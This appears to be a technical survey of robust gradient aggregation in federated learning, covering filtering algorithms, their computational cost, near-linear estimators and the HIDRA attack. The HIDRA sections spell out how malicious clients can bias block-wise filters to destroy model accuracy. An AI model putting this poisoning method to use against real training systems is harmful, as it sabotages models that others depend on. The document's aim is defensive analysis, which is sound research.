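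*Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Approximating Extreme Eigenvalues* (Tropp, 2021) gives an error bound with explicit constants. After an initial period with little progress, the expected error falls in proportion to 1/k², compared with 1/k for power iteration. For 100 vectors, with at most 99 non-zero eigenvalues, the bound guarantees an expected error of at most 10 per cent after seven passes. The simplest implementation in the paper needs about 15 multiplications by XᵀX to do this, or 8 × 10⁸ operations. The initial period is shorter when the eigenvalues decay quickly, for instance when the j-th is proportional to 1/j.

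### Why a near-top direction is enough

Filtering uses the top direction for two purposes, and an approximate direction is good enough for both. The first is to score the vectors. The proof that a round removes, on average, more corrupted vectors than clean ones holds for any direction in which the variance exceeds kσ², where k is again the threshold multiple.

The server also uses the variance along this direction to decide when to stop. If the direction has at least (1 − α) of the top variance, and the variance along it is below kσ², then the top variance is below kσ²/(1 − α). The part of the bias bound that comes from surviving corrupted vectors therefore grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − α). In the earlier example with k = 9 and ε = 0.1, this part rises from σ to 1.05σ when α = 0.1 and to 1.41σ when α = 0.5. The bound is still of order √ε·σ.

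Musco and Musco make a similar point about principal component analysis, which summarises data by its directions of greatest variance. They call it "overkill" to distinguish between two close singular values. A filter can tolerate even more error, because choosing the wrong one of two directions with similar variance adds at most one extra round.

### Is the bottleneck fundamental?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computation needed to find the top direction is inherent to strong aggregation, rather than a weakness of particular algorithms. On this view, practical versions have to split long vectors into blocks, which opens them to attack. Their main evidence is a reduction, which turns a fast solution to one problem into a fast solution to another. Their Theorem 2 states that, on a certain class of inputs, anyone with a strong aggregator that runs in time T can approximate the top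 direction in time T plus roughly nd. If the top direction of such inputs is hard to find, strong aggregation must be hard too.

The inputs contain (1 − ε)n clean vectors from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The remaining εn are corrupted. Half of them lie along a random unit vector b₁ and half along another, b₂, perpendicular to the first. They are all about √d from the origin, as the clean vectors are, so they can't be identified by length.

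Along b₁ − b₂, the two corrupted groups lie on opposite sides of the mean, and the variance is about εd/2. Along b₁ + b₂ they lie on the same side and drag the mean with them, which reduces the variance to about (1 − ε)εd/2. The top direction is therefore close to b₁ − b₂, and the reduction recovers it like this:

1. Compute the plain mean of all the vectors and subtract the output of the strong aggregator. The difference points roughly along b₁ + b₂, because only the plain mean follows the corrupted vectors.
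2. Rescale every vector to length 1 and compute its inner product with this difference. The εn largest results belong to the corrupted vectors.
3. Pick two corrupted vectors that are perpendicular to each other, and subtract one from the other after rescaling. The result is b₁ − b₂, up to sign.

The reduction is sound in outline, but it doesn't establish how hard the top direction is to find. For that, Choudhary and colleagues rely on the best known algorithms, whose running time they give as the smaller of Õ(n²d) and O(d³). The first bound comes from power iteration, which takes time of order nd·log(d)/α. They want an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and setting α = 1/n gives n²d·log d. Right after the proof, however, they mention only the d³ algorithms and say they know of nothing faster for the constructed inputs.

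Even at face value, these figures aren't much of a barrier for gradient averaging. With 100 vectors and d = 2¹⁸, n²d is about seven million times smaller than d³. d³ is smaller than n²d only when there are more vectors than dimensions.

The constructed inputs also take less computation than the figure of n²d, which applies when there may be no gap between the first two eigenvalues. Here the two differ by a fraction of about ε, so each pass of power iteration multiplies the unwanted component along b₁ + b₂ by about 1 − ε. Reducing that component to 1/n of the wanted one takes about ln(n)/ε passes. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 45 passes, or 2.4 × 10⁹ operations. If ε is fixed, the running time is near-linear in the size of the input.

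An even simpler method works on these inputs. The server picks a vector at random and computes its inner product with all the others. Two corrupted vectors from the same group have an inner product of about d, or 262,144, whereas two clean vectors have one of around √d, or 512. The server needs about 3/ε random picks on average to draw vectors from both groups, and each pick takes about nd operations.

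A filter would not need to separate the two directions, because the variance along b₁ + b₂ is within a fraction ε of the maximum and all the corrupted vectors lie far out along either direction.

Theorem 2 rules out a strong aggregator that is much faster than every method of finding the top direction on these inputs. Since near-linear methods of finding that direction exist, the theorem leaves room for near-linear aggregators. Choudhary and colleagues list two published aggregators with near-linear running times. They set one aside because they know of no solver that is efficient in high dimensions for the optimisation problem it relies on, and the other because its analysis assumes knowledge of the number of corrupted directions. These practical objections don't show that the cost is unavoidable. In their conclusion, they restrict the claim to deterministic aggregators meant to work for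 all feasible distributions, and suggest randomised defences as future work. Two of the three researchers, Kolluri and Saxena, later co-wrote the paper by Lee and colleagues that proposes RandEigen.

### The number of rounds

A fast search for the direction of greatest variance shortens each round, but the filter may still need up to 2εn rounds if the attacker spreads the corrupted vectors over perpendicular directions. Choudhary and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested an older attack designed for the trimmed mean. The strong aggregators removed every poisoned gradient, but only one at a time, and each removal required a d³ computation. Training became so slow that the researchers tested this attack for only 20 steps.

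With 100 vectors and ε = 0.1, the limit is 20 rounds. If each round takes 14 passes, power iteration takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ operations in total, compared with 2.6 × 10⁹ to compute the matrix of inner products. The server computes that matrix only once. When it removes a vector, it deletes the corresponding row and column and adjusts the remaining entries for the new mean, without going back to the long vectors. Twenty further decompositions of a 100 × 100 matrix add about 2 × 10⁷ operations, so with 100 clients, exact filtering on whole gradients takes little more computation than a single exact search.

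The advantage disappears as n grows. A training step that averages 10,000 gradients of the same length would need 2.6 × 10¹³ multiplications for the inner products alone, which is 10,000 times the size of the input. Power iteration avoids the n² term within a round, but over up to 2εn rounds it can still take on the order of εn²d operations, multiplied by the number of passes per round. To run in near-linear time when n is large, a filter has to use fewer rounds or shorten the vectors by random projection so that each round takes far fewer than nd operations.

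## Splitting gradients into blocks, and the attack that exploits it

Zhu and colleagues presented the first practical version of strong aggregation in 2023 at AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference. The server splits each vector into blocks of about 1,000 entries, filters each block separately and joins the results. This made strong aggregation feasible for small neural networks, and it withstood the attacks known at the time. However, the guarantee holds only within each block. HIDRA, an attack that Choudhary and colleagues published in 2024, biases all the blocks at once, and the total bias again grows like √d.

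### Filtering block by block

Zhu and colleagues proved their theorems for filters that work on whole vectors. Finding the top variance of an entire model required too much computation for their experiments, so they cut each layer of the network into blocks of 1,000 entries. For every block, the server takes the corresponding 1,000 numbers from each client and runs the filter or the no-regret method on these short vectors. It then joins the resulting means end to end to form the update.

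If the server uses full eigendecompositions, a block of m entries takes on the order of m³ operations, so all d/m blocks take on the order of d·m², instead of d³ for the undivided gradient. For a network with 320,000 parameters and blocks of 1,000 entries, that is 3.2 × 10¹¹ operations per round of filtering instead of 3.3 × 10¹⁶. The covariance matrix of one block fits into 4 MB.

In the main tests, 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, trained a small image-recognition network. Zhu and colleagues ran six published attacks, three of which plant backdoors, and compared their aggregators with nine other defences. Block-wise filtering and the block-wise no-regret method performed well under every attack, while each of the other defences failed against at least one. The trimmed mean failed against an attack designed to defeat it, and both the trimmed mean and the median failed against one of the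 backdoor attacks.

These results were better than any earlier defence had achieved in the same tests. But all six attacks were older than the block-wise defence, so none targeted the cuts between blocks. Zhu and colleagues write that splitting the entries into K groups raises the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by a factor of √K, but they leave out the details. They end by asking whether a simple and practical protocol could combine the optimal statistical rate with linear running time.

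### How the biases of the blocks add up

The filter's guarantee still holds within each block. Let σ now be the largest standard deviation of the clean vectors in any direction within a block. The bias of that block is then at most of order √ε·σ. Different blocks cover different entries, so their squared errors add. If each of c blocks has a bias of b, the joined vector has a bias of √c·b, which is at most of order √(εc)·σ. With blocks of fixed length, c is proportional to d, so the bound grows like √d.

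This is only an upper limit unless an attacker can reach it in every block at the same time, and HIDRA does so up to a constant factor. In each block, the attacker replaces εn vectors with copies of a single vector at a distance D from the honest mean. To stop the model from learning, the attacker chooses the direction that opposes the honest update. Choudhary and colleagues work out how large D can be before the filter reacts:

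- The corrupted vectors shift the mean by εD, so they lie (1 − ε)D from the new mean and add ε(1 − ε)²D² to the variance.
- The clean vectors lie εD from the new mean on average, and they contribute at most σ² + ε²D².

If the threshold is kσ², the variance stays within it as long as σ² + (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²)·D² is at most kσ². Solving for D and multiplying by ε gives the bias of one block:

b = √ε · √((k − 1)/(ε + (1 − ε)²)) · σ.

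Choudhary and colleagues also prove that the variance stays below the threshold in every other direction. The filter therefore stops in its first round and returns the plain mean of all the vectors, including the corrupted ones.

For ε = 0.2 and k = √20, each corrupted vector lies about 4.5σ from the honest mean, and the bias of one block is 0.91σ. This is slightly less than the 0.96σ that the basic filter can accept with these settings, because the calculation overstates the clean vectors' contribution. Over 320 blocks, the bias reaches 16.3σ. The table applies the formula to the two network sizes in the experiments, about 320,000 and 1.7 million parameters, with blocks of 1,000 entries and the same k.

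| Corrupted fraction ε | One block | 320 blocks | 1,700 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19σ | 3.4σ | 7.7σ |
| 0.05 | 0.43σ | 7.6σ | 17.6σ |
| 0.1 | 0.62σ | 11.0σ | 25.5σ |
| 0.2 | 0.91σ | 16.3σ | 37.5σ |

With the more cautious threshold of k = 9, the bias at ε = 0.2 rises to 1.38σ in one block and 24.7σ over 320 blocks.

The defender could set each block's threshold in proportion to the clean variance there, but Choudhary and colleagues point out that the attacker would then use the same thresholds. Separate thresholds prevent the larger biases that a common threshold allows in blocks where the clean vectors vary little, but the squared biases still add up across blocks.

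Block-wise filtering lies between the trimmed mean, which treats each entry separately, and the ordinary filter, which treats the whole gradient as a single block. It shares the trimmed mean's weakness because the server judges each block separately and never combines the evidence, even though the same 20 clients deviate in all 320 blocks. Along the direction that joins all the blocks, the corrupted vectors lie about 81σ from the honest mean.

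If σ stays the same, making the blocks four times as long only halves the total bias, while full eigendecompositions take 16 times as long.

### What HIDRA did to trained models

Choudhary and colleagues copied the main settings of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, including the block length and the threshold. They split the training data evenly at random among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and trained small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each dataset has ten classes, so random guessing is right about 10 per cent of the time. Training ran for 100 rounds on the first two datasets and 400 on CIFAR10.

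An attacker with full knowledge sees every client's honest update, while one with partial knowledge sees only those of the 20 malicious clients. The table gives the fall in the model's final accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Parameters | Filtering, full knowledge | No-regret, full knowledge | Filtering, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
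| CIFAR10 | 1.7 million | 62 | not run | 26 |

On MNIST, accuracy under filtering fell from 94 to 7 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Older attacks reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent in the same set-up. Choudhary and colleagues did not test the no-regret method on CIFAR10 because training one model with it would have taken several days. They could not test sum-of-squares aggregation at all, because current solvers cannot handle more than about ten dimensions in reasonable time.

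Limiting HIDRA to partial knowledge made little difference on the two simpler datasets but more than halved the damage on CIFAR10. Even so, HIDRA with partial knowledge did more harm than the older attacks did with full knowledge.

With the threshold used in the experiments, the formula gives a bias of about 0.05 per round for the MNIST network, or roughly 0.0001 per parameter. These small shifts do so much damage because they oppose the honest update in every block and every round.

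Choudhary and colleagues also varied the corrupted fraction ε from 0.01 to 0.2, always giving the attacker full knowledge. On Fashion-MNIST, corrupting 5 per cent of the clients reduced accuracy by 74 points, about as much as corrupting 20 per cent did in the main experiment. Accuracy on CIFAR10 fell less, by just over 20 points at ε = 0.1. On both MNIST and CIFAR10, accuracy fell most sharply between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The bias in the formula rises by only about half over that range, so the harm to a model isn't proportional to the bias of a single step.

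To test the theory, Choudhary and colleagues measured the bias in the tenth round of training while increasing the number of dimensions. They report that it matched the prediction almost exactly and grew like √d on all three datasets, with similar results in the other rounds they sampled. Their plotted prediction does not subtract the clean variance, so it is about 13 per cent higher than the formula from the proof (18.5σ instead of 16.3σ for 320 blocks), but it still grows like √d. The match mainly confirms that the filters removed nothing, because the bias is ε times the attacker's chosen distance whenever the corrupted vectors survive.

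The evidence on accuracy is strong for this defence and this kind of network, but it comes from one small architecture and from clients whose data all follow the same distribution. The paper's reviewers raised the first of these limitations.

### A tight bound and a broken shortcut

What HIDRA implies depends on the length of the vector. For vectors short enough to filter whole, the attack shows that the bound of order √ε·σ is tight. At ε = 0.2 and k = √20, the basic filter is certified to limit the bias to 1.56σ. HIDRA achieves a bias of 0.91σ, so a better analysis of the same filter could lower the limit by at most a factor of 1.7.

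The attack uses the gap between the threshold and the clean variance, which is the k − 1 in the formula. Unlike the earlier proof that some bias of order √ε is unavoidable, it doesn't depend on honest values far out in the tail. It can therefore cause a bias of order √ε even when the clean vectors are Gaussian and a better method could keep the error close to order ε.

HIDRA defeats filtering in blocks for long vectors, but not filtering on whole vectors, whose bias bound is proven for every attack. Choudhary and colleagues did not test whole-vector filtering because they considered the search for the top direction to need too much computation, and they offered their reduction theorem as evidence that this computation is unavoidable.

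With 100 clients and vectors of 320,000 entries, computing the matrix of inner products takes about a hundredth of the multiplications needed for full eigendecompositions of the 320 blocks. The matrix for the whole vectors is the sum of the matrices for the blocks, because the inner product of two vectors is the sum of the inner products of their pieces. A server that filters each block using inner products has therefore already done most of the computation needed to filter the whole vector.

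It is less certain how much whole-vector filtering would reduce the bias. Its bound is a multiple of the largest standard deviation of the whole vectors, σ_w, which can be much larger than σ. If each of the c blocks has a top variance of σ², then σ_w² is at most cσ². It reaches this maximum when the blocks vary in step, which makes the two bounds equal. It is at least cσ²/(n − 1), for the same reason that the gap between weak and strong aggregators is limited. With 100 clients, the improvement is therefore at most about tenfold, however long the vectors are.

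The gain from filtering whole vectors may be much smaller. If all entries of the clean vectors are independent and have the same variance, a standard result on random matrices gives σ_w of about 14σ for 100 clients and 320,000 parameters. The block-wise bound contains a factor of √320, about 18, so filtering whole vectors would tighten it only by a factor of 1.3. A whole-vector filter with k = √20 would detect HIDRA in this case, but it would accept a version with shifts 10 to 15 per cent smaller. With 10,000 vectors instead of 100, the bound would tighten by a factor of about 3.5. Real gradients are not independent across entries, and Choudhary and colleagues do not report how the clean updates varied from block to block. Their experiments show how badly block-wise filtering can fail, but not how much accuracy a whole-vector filter would have saved.

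Choudhary and colleagues did not design HIDRA to be stealthy, and they acknowledge that a specialised defence could detect it. For example, all the malicious clients send the same vector, which a server could easily check for. Such a check would not restore the guarantee, because an attacker who knew about it could vary the vectors slightly. They propose no countermeasure, but suggest faster algorithms with proofs, defences tailored to particular gradient distributions, and randomised defences for future work.

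Splitting the gradient at random would not be enough to stop the attack. Even if the server secretly shuffled the entries before dividing them into blocks, an attacker could spread the shift evenly over all entries, so that every block contained about the same share of it. Randomness is more useful for reducing the computation needed to filter the whole vector, which is how Lee and colleagues use it in RandEigen.

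## Near-linear-time algorithms from robust statistics

By 2019, theorists had published strong aggregators that run in near-linear time regardless of how many directions the attacker uses. Some solve an optimisation problem that sets the weights of all the vectors together. Others keep the rounds of the ordinary filter but score each vector along many directions at once. These aggregators provably achieve the optimal order of bias, though with large constants. The published experiments do not extend to training neural networks.

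### Corruption in many directions

An attacker can slow down single-direction filtering by spreading the corrupted vectors across many directions. Suppose a server averages 10,000 gradients, of which 1,000 are corrupted, and stops filtering when the largest variance in any direction is at most nine times the clean variance σ². If all 1,000 lie in the same direction from the clean mean, the filter acts only when they are more than about 9.5σ away. At that distance, they shift the average by about 0.95σ.

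The attacker can instead form 100 groups of ten and send each in its own perpendicular direction. Ten vectors add little variance, so each group can go out to about 90σ before the filter reacts. Each group then shifts the mean by 0.09σ, and the 100 perpendicular shifts combine to √100 × 0.09σ, or 0.9σ. Spreading out therefore gives the attacker no extra bias at the threshold. But if the groups lie somewhat further out, the filter may need 100 rounds to remove them instead of one.

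This works only if the groups have clearly different variances. If the variances are equal, every mixture of the 100 directions is also a top direction, and a search from a random start returns a mixture along which many groups score highly.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, showed that filtering performs well on synthetic and real data, but it remained slow in the worst case. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, gave its worst-case running time as d rounds of Õ(nd) each, or Õ(nd²) in total.

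### Weights from a semidefinite program

Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, choose the weights of all the vectors together. Their method starts from a guess ν for the clean mean. The server gives each vector xᵢ a weight wᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), so the server can ignore at most a fraction ε of the vectors completely. Within these limits, it looks for the weights that minimise the largest eigenvalue of

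w₁(x₁ − ν)(x₁ − ν)ᵀ + … + wₙ(xₙ − ν)(xₙ − ν)ᵀ.

This matrix is like a covariance matrix but measures deviations from ν instead of from the mean. The task is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with constraints on the eigenvalues of a matrix.

The minimum depends on how far the guess ν is from the clean mean. If the clean vectors have variance 1 in every direction and ν is at distance r from their mean, their average squared distance from ν along the line between the two points is 1 + r². Re-weighting cannot lower this value much, because most of the weight has to stay on clean vectors. For clean data with thin tails, Cheng and colleagues prove that the minimum lies between 1 + 0.9r² and 1 + 1.1r², unless r is small.

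The program has a dual, a companion maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Its solution is a d × d matrix M whose eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1, so M represents a set of perpendicular directions with a weight on each. M maximises the average of the smallest (1 − ε)n values of (xᵢ − ν)ᵀM(xᵢ − ν). If ν is far from the clean mean, M puts most of its weight on directions close to the line between them, and its top eigenvector gives the direction to move the guess ν.

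The algorithm has four steps:

1. Take the coordinate-wise median of the vectors as the guess ν.
2. Solve the program and its dual approximately.
3. If the largest eigenvalue is close to 1, return the weighted mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, estimate r from the optimal value and move ν that far along the top eigenvector of M. Since the eigenvector has no preferred sign, try both ends and keep the one with the smaller minimum. Go back to step 2.

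The eigenvector lies within about 35 degrees of the line through the current guess and the clean mean, so each move shortens the distance between them by at least a quarter. The first guess, the median, is at a distance of order ε√d from the clean mean, so the number of moves grows like log d. With all constants set to 1, the algorithm takes about 17 moves for d = 2¹⁸ and ε = 0.1. When only the variance of the clean vectors is bounded, the algorithm is almost the same and its bias is of order √ε·σ.

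Most of the running time goes into step 2. Cheng and colleagues rewrite the program in a form for which fast approximate solvers already existed. The running time of the solver they use grows with the inverse sixth power of the relative error allowed, and their proof needs that error to be of order ε, so the total is Õ(nd/ε⁶).

The factor 1/ε⁶ is a million for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Õ(nd/ε⁶) is less than ordinary filtering's Õ(nd²) only if ε exceeds d^(−1/6). This threshold is 0.125 for d = 2¹⁸ and about 0.03 for d = 2³⁰. The method is near-linear if ε is a fixed constant, but at realistic values of ε it may be no faster than ordinary filtering.

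### Averaging in blocks before solving

Depersin and Lecué (2019), in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time*, removed the factor 1/ε⁶ by first averaging the vectors in blocks. The server splits the n vectors at random into K blocks of equal size, computes each block's mean, and solves a similar program for the K means. These blocks are groups of whole vectors, unlike the blocks of entries that HIDRA exploits.

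A corrupted vector can spoil only one block, so if K is at least 300 times the number of corrupted vectors, at most one block in 300 contains any. The program allows for one bad block in ten whatever ε is, so a fixed accuracy is enough. The server uses a median along the proposed direction to choose the length of each move, and does not need to know the clean variance.

Averaging vectors in blocks increases the corrupted share of the inputs but reduces the scatter of the clean ones. If ε = 0.0001 and each block holds 100 vectors, up to 1 per cent of the block means are corrupted, while the standard deviation of the clean ones falls from σ to σ/10. The optimal bias, up to a constant factor, is then √0.01 × σ/10 = 0.01σ, which equals √ε·σ for the original vectors.

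This calculation uses the variance of the distribution behind the vectors. The observed top variance may not fall at all when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. For n vectors with d independent entries of variance 1, and d much larger than n, it is about d/n. Averaging in blocks of b leaves n/b means whose entries have variance 1/b, and the top variance is again about (d/b)/(n/b) = d/n. In the error bound, a separate term for the total variance accounts for this:

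808 · (1200 · √(tr(Σ)/n) + √(1200 · ‖Σ‖₂ · K/n)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the distribution and tr(Σ), the sum of its diagonal, is the total variance. The algorithm runs in time Õ(nd + uKd), where u is a whole number chosen by the user, and it fails with probability at most exp(−K/180,000) + 10⁻ᵘ.

Since K cannot exceed n, the theorem covers corrupted fractions of at most 1/300, which rules out even one malicious client among 100. If K is 300 times the number of corrupted vectors, the second term alone is 484,800·√ε·σ. The bound on the failure probability drops below one half only when K exceeds about 125,000.

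Depersin and Lecué say that they did not optimise the constants, so the algorithm may work far better than its theorem guarantees. The constants have not improved in later use. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) uses the estimator to solve other estimation problems and repeats the theorem with the same numbers.

### Scoring many directions at once

Dong and colleagues keep the filter's rounds and change the scores. Let C be the covariance matrix of the received vectors and x̄ their mean. The quantum entropy score of vector xᵢ is

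τᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ U (xᵢ − x̄), where U = exp(αC)/tr exp(αC).

The exponential of a symmetric matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix itself, with each eigenvalue λ replaced by e^λ. If v₁, …, v_d are the eigenvectors of C and λ₁, …, λ_d the variances along them, the score is therefore a weighted average of squared distances:

τᵢ = p₁(v₁ · (xᵢ − x̄))² + … + p_d(v_d · (xᵢ − x̄))², with pⱼ proportional to e^(αλⱼ).

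Directions with higher variance get more weight, but none gets all of it. The parameter α controls how sharply the weight concentrates. At α = 0, every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts, as in the ordinary filter. The method gets its name because U balances high variance against high entropy, using the entropy that physicists define for quantum states, though the computation involves no quantum physics.

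An example with 1,000 dimensions shows the difference. The clean vectors have variance 1 in every direction, so their squared distance from the mean is about 1,000. Three corrupted groups, each 1 per cent of the list, lie along three perpendicular directions at squared distances of 1,000, 900 and 800. The attacker adds a little random scatter to the second and third groups to bring those vectors' squared lengths to about 1,000. To keep the mean in place and the arithmetic simple, each group is split evenly between opposite sides of the mean, as in the synthetic data that Dong and colleagues used. The last row of the table sets α to 4 divided by the top variance, the rule of thumb from their experiments.

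| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Clean vectors, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (α = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top direction only | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Quantum entropy | 35 | 22 | 14 | 1 |

The entropy scores expose all three groups of corrupted vectors in one round, whereas the top direction exposes only the first. Length does not distinguish the corrupted vectors from the clean ones.

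The clean vectors survive for the same reason as in the ordinary filter. Their average score is now a weighted average of their variances in different directions, so it is still at most σ² plus a term for the shifted mean.

### How many rounds the entropy scores need

The algorithm with the proven guarantee is more complex than repeated scoring with a fixed α. It lowers the weights of suspicious vectors in stages. In each round of a stage, the server adds up the covariance matrices from the earlier rounds, divides the sum by the top variance at the start of the stage, and computes U from the result. A direction whose variance stays high therefore gains weight in U from round to round. If the weighted total of the scores exceeds a third of the starting top variance, the server lowers the weights of high-scoring vectors until the total is at most a third of what it was. This removes more weight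 from corrupted vectors than from clean ones.

The proof uses matrix multiplicative weights, which extends the weighting rule behind the no-regret method from lists of options to directions in space. It shows that after T rounds, the top variance is at most

(2/3 + ln(d)/T)

times its value at the start of the stage. With T = 20·ln(d), this factor is about 0.72, so each stage lowers the top variance by more than a quarter. The server needs on the order of log d stages of log d rounds, or (log d)² rounds in total, however many directions the attacker uses.

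For d = 2¹⁸, the limit of 20·ln(d) rounds per stage is about 250. Before the first stage, the server discards extremely distant vectors, which caps the top variance at about 4dn/δ times the clean variance, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 100 vectors and δ = 0.1, it can take 56 stages to reduce this ratio to the stopping threshold of 100. The limit across all stages is then about 14,000 rounds, whereas ordinary filtering needs at most 20 rounds for 100 vectors and ε = 0.1.

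Real runs would probably be much shorter, because a stage ends as soon as the variance has fallen far enough. But with these constants and ε = 0.1, the entropy scores lower the limit only when a batch has more than around 100,000 vectors.

### Estimating the scores with a sketch

Computing the exponential of a d × d matrix directly would take even longer than filtering with a full eigendecomposition. Dong and colleagues avoid building the matrix. Apart from a common factor, τᵢ is the squared length of exp(αC/2)(xᵢ − x̄), and three steps are enough to estimate it:

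1. Replace the exponential by a polynomial in C whose degree is of order log d. Multiplying a vector by the polynomial takes only repeated passes over the data, as in power iteration.
2. Draw r random vectors, with r of order log(n/δ), and multiply each by the polynomial. This gives an r × d matrix A.
3. Compute the squared length of A(xᵢ − x̄) for every i, and divide by tr(AAᵀ).

With high probability, every estimate is within 10 per cent of the true score. This error is harmless because the filter needs only a clear majority of the total score to come from corrupted vectors. The server uses the random projection only to compute the scores and still averages the full vectors, so it doesn't have to reconstruct a long vector from a short one.

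For small n, the server does not need the sketch, because the matrix of inner products already gives each vector's squared distance from the mean along every eigenvector. The exact entropy score is a weighted sum of these squared distances, so a server that filters with inner products can switch to entropy scores with almost no extra computation.

### What the guarantees cover

The table compares the three theorems for clean vectors with bounded variance. Bias here is measured from the mean of the distribution that the clean vectors are drawn from.

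| | Semidefinite program | Block means | Entropy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Õ(nd/ε⁶) | Õ(nd + uKd) | Õ(nd·log(1/δ)) |
| Order of the bias | √ε·σ | √(tr(Σ)/n) + σ·√(K/n) | (√ε + √(d/(nδ)) + √(d·log(d/δ)/n))·σ |
| Vectors needed | order d·log(d)/ε | at least 300 per corrupted vector | no minimum, but the bias grows as n falls |
| Corrupted fraction | below 1/3 | at most 1/300 | below an unspecified constant |
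| Chance of failure | 1/10 | exp(−K/180,000) + 10⁻ᵘ | δ + exp(−εn) |
| Settings | ε and σ² | K and u | δ, σ² and an upper limit on ε |

For d = 2¹⁸ and ε = 0.1, d·log(d)/ε is about 33 million vectors. With 100 vectors, the term √(d/n) in the bound for entropy scores is 51.

Despite these two figures, a server can still use the algorithms to limit the attacker's influence on the vectors that arrived. Dong and colleagues also prove a theorem for any fixed list in which the clean part has bounded variance. If the bias is measured from the mean of that clean part, the d/n terms disappear and the bias is of order √ε·σ, even when n is much smaller than d. The exp(−εn) term in the failure probability also disappears.

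Cheng and colleagues' proof similarly requires that leaving out a small fraction of the clean vectors changes their mean and variance only slightly, and that no clean vector is extremely far from the mean. Both conditions hold automatically relative to the vectors' own mean and variance when ε is small and n is at most of order d/ε.

The constants are a more serious obstacle. The entropy filter stops once the top variance falls to about 100 times the clean variance, whereas the ordinary filter typically uses a multiple of at most 9. For ε = 0.001, the printed constants give a bias bound of 0.70σ, compared with 0.095σ from the ordinary filter's certificate at k = 9. One step of the proof also requires 9ε < 1/60, so the corrupted fraction must be below 1/540. A more careful analysis could probably improve these numbers, but the theorem as printed gives no bound when 5 per cent of clients are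 malicious.

Failure probabilities matter more in training than in a single estimate. If each step has a 1-in-10 chance of failing, a run of 400 steps will have about 40 failures. Repetition can reduce the part of that risk that comes from the solver's random choices, with relatively little extra computation. For entropy scores, keeping the total risk over 400 steps below 1 per cent requires a per-step failure probability of δ = 1/40,000, which multiplies the running time by about 11.

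### Memory and streams of vectors

An algorithm that runs in near-linear time can still need a lot of memory. At four bytes per entry, one gradient with 2³⁰ entries takes up 4.3 gigabytes, and 1,000 of them take up 4.3 terabytes. Earlier efficient algorithms stored the whole dataset, which takes memory at least quadratic in d once the number of samples reaches d. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* presents an algorithm that reads the vectors once, in sequence, and uses memory nearly linear in d. Its error is still near-optimal in a strengthened version of Huber's contamination model.

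This would suit a server that receives gradients one at a time, but the guarantee is for the mean of the underlying distribution. In general, estimating that mean to within √ε·σ takes on the order of d/ε vectors from the same distribution, and successive training steps cannot supply them. A server that averages fewer than d vectors already needs less than quadratic memory, so the saving is largest when the server averages d or more, which is rare in training.

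### Experiments with entropy scores

Dong and colleagues tested entropy scores on outlier detection, where the task is to rank items by how suspicious they are, and published their code. They measured the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random clean item, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. They did not test the complete mean estimator or train a model with it.

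They built three kinds of data:

- Gaussian vectors in 128 dimensions, with outliers along several perpendicular directions;
- numerical representations of words from a Sherlock Holmes novel, mixed with words from Wikipedia articles;
- CIFAR10 images of 1,024 pixels, some with artificial dead pixels.

On all three, entropy scores outperformed both length and the top direction for a wide range of α. On the synthetic data, their lead over the top direction grew with the number of corrupted directions, as the theory predicts. An approximate version that runs in near-linear time also outperformed the two simpler scores on synthetic data in 8,192 dimensions. The smallest networks that Choudhary and colleagues attacked have 320,000 parameters, about 40 times as many.

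The results were worse on InternetAds, a standard test set with 10 per cent outliers. Entropy scores reached 0.63, ahead of 0.54 for the top direction but behind 0.72 for plain length and 0.86 for a method based on distance to the nearest neighbours. The outliers in that set stand out individually, so a method that looks for joint deviations has little advantage.

In their word and image tests, Dong and colleagues first whitened the data, meaning they rescaled it so that the clean items varied about equally in all directions. Without this step, a direction in which clean data vary a lot looks suspicious. Whitening requires a separate clean dataset. Their faster version uses only the top 0.3d directions, or about 79,000 for d = 2¹⁸, and finding them would take at least that many clean gradients. The theorem holds without whitening, but its bound grows with the clean variance. Because the experiments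 used whitened data, they provide little evidence about gradients that vary much more in some directions than in others.

### Two reasons for setting the algorithms aside

In their HIDRA paper, Choudhary and colleagues set aside two near-linear aggregators, with running times of O(nd/ε⁶) and O(nd·polylog d), where polylog d means a power of log d. The first running time matches that of the semidefinite program of Cheng and colleagues. The second aggregator is most likely the entropy filter, which has this running time and was designed for corruption in many directions.

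They objected that the semidefinite program lacked an efficient solver. Dong and colleagues likewise called such solvers "not yet practical" in 2019, and the factor 1/ε⁶ supports this. The objection is weaker for small n. The program depends only on the distances and angles between the vectors and the guess, so the server can rewrite 100 vectors and a guess exactly as points in about 100 dimensions. After the server computes the inner products once, the size of the program no longer depends on d.

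Their objection to the other algorithm, that the number of corrupted directions must be known, doesn't apply to the entropy filter. In its theorem, the filter takes the vectors, δ, an upper limit on ε and a bound on the clean variance, and it sets α from the largest variance it measures. The number of directions matters only in the outlier-detection experiments, where the best fixed α fell as the number of directions rose, though α = 4 worked well throughout. The large constants and the need for a variance bound would have been better reasons for caution.

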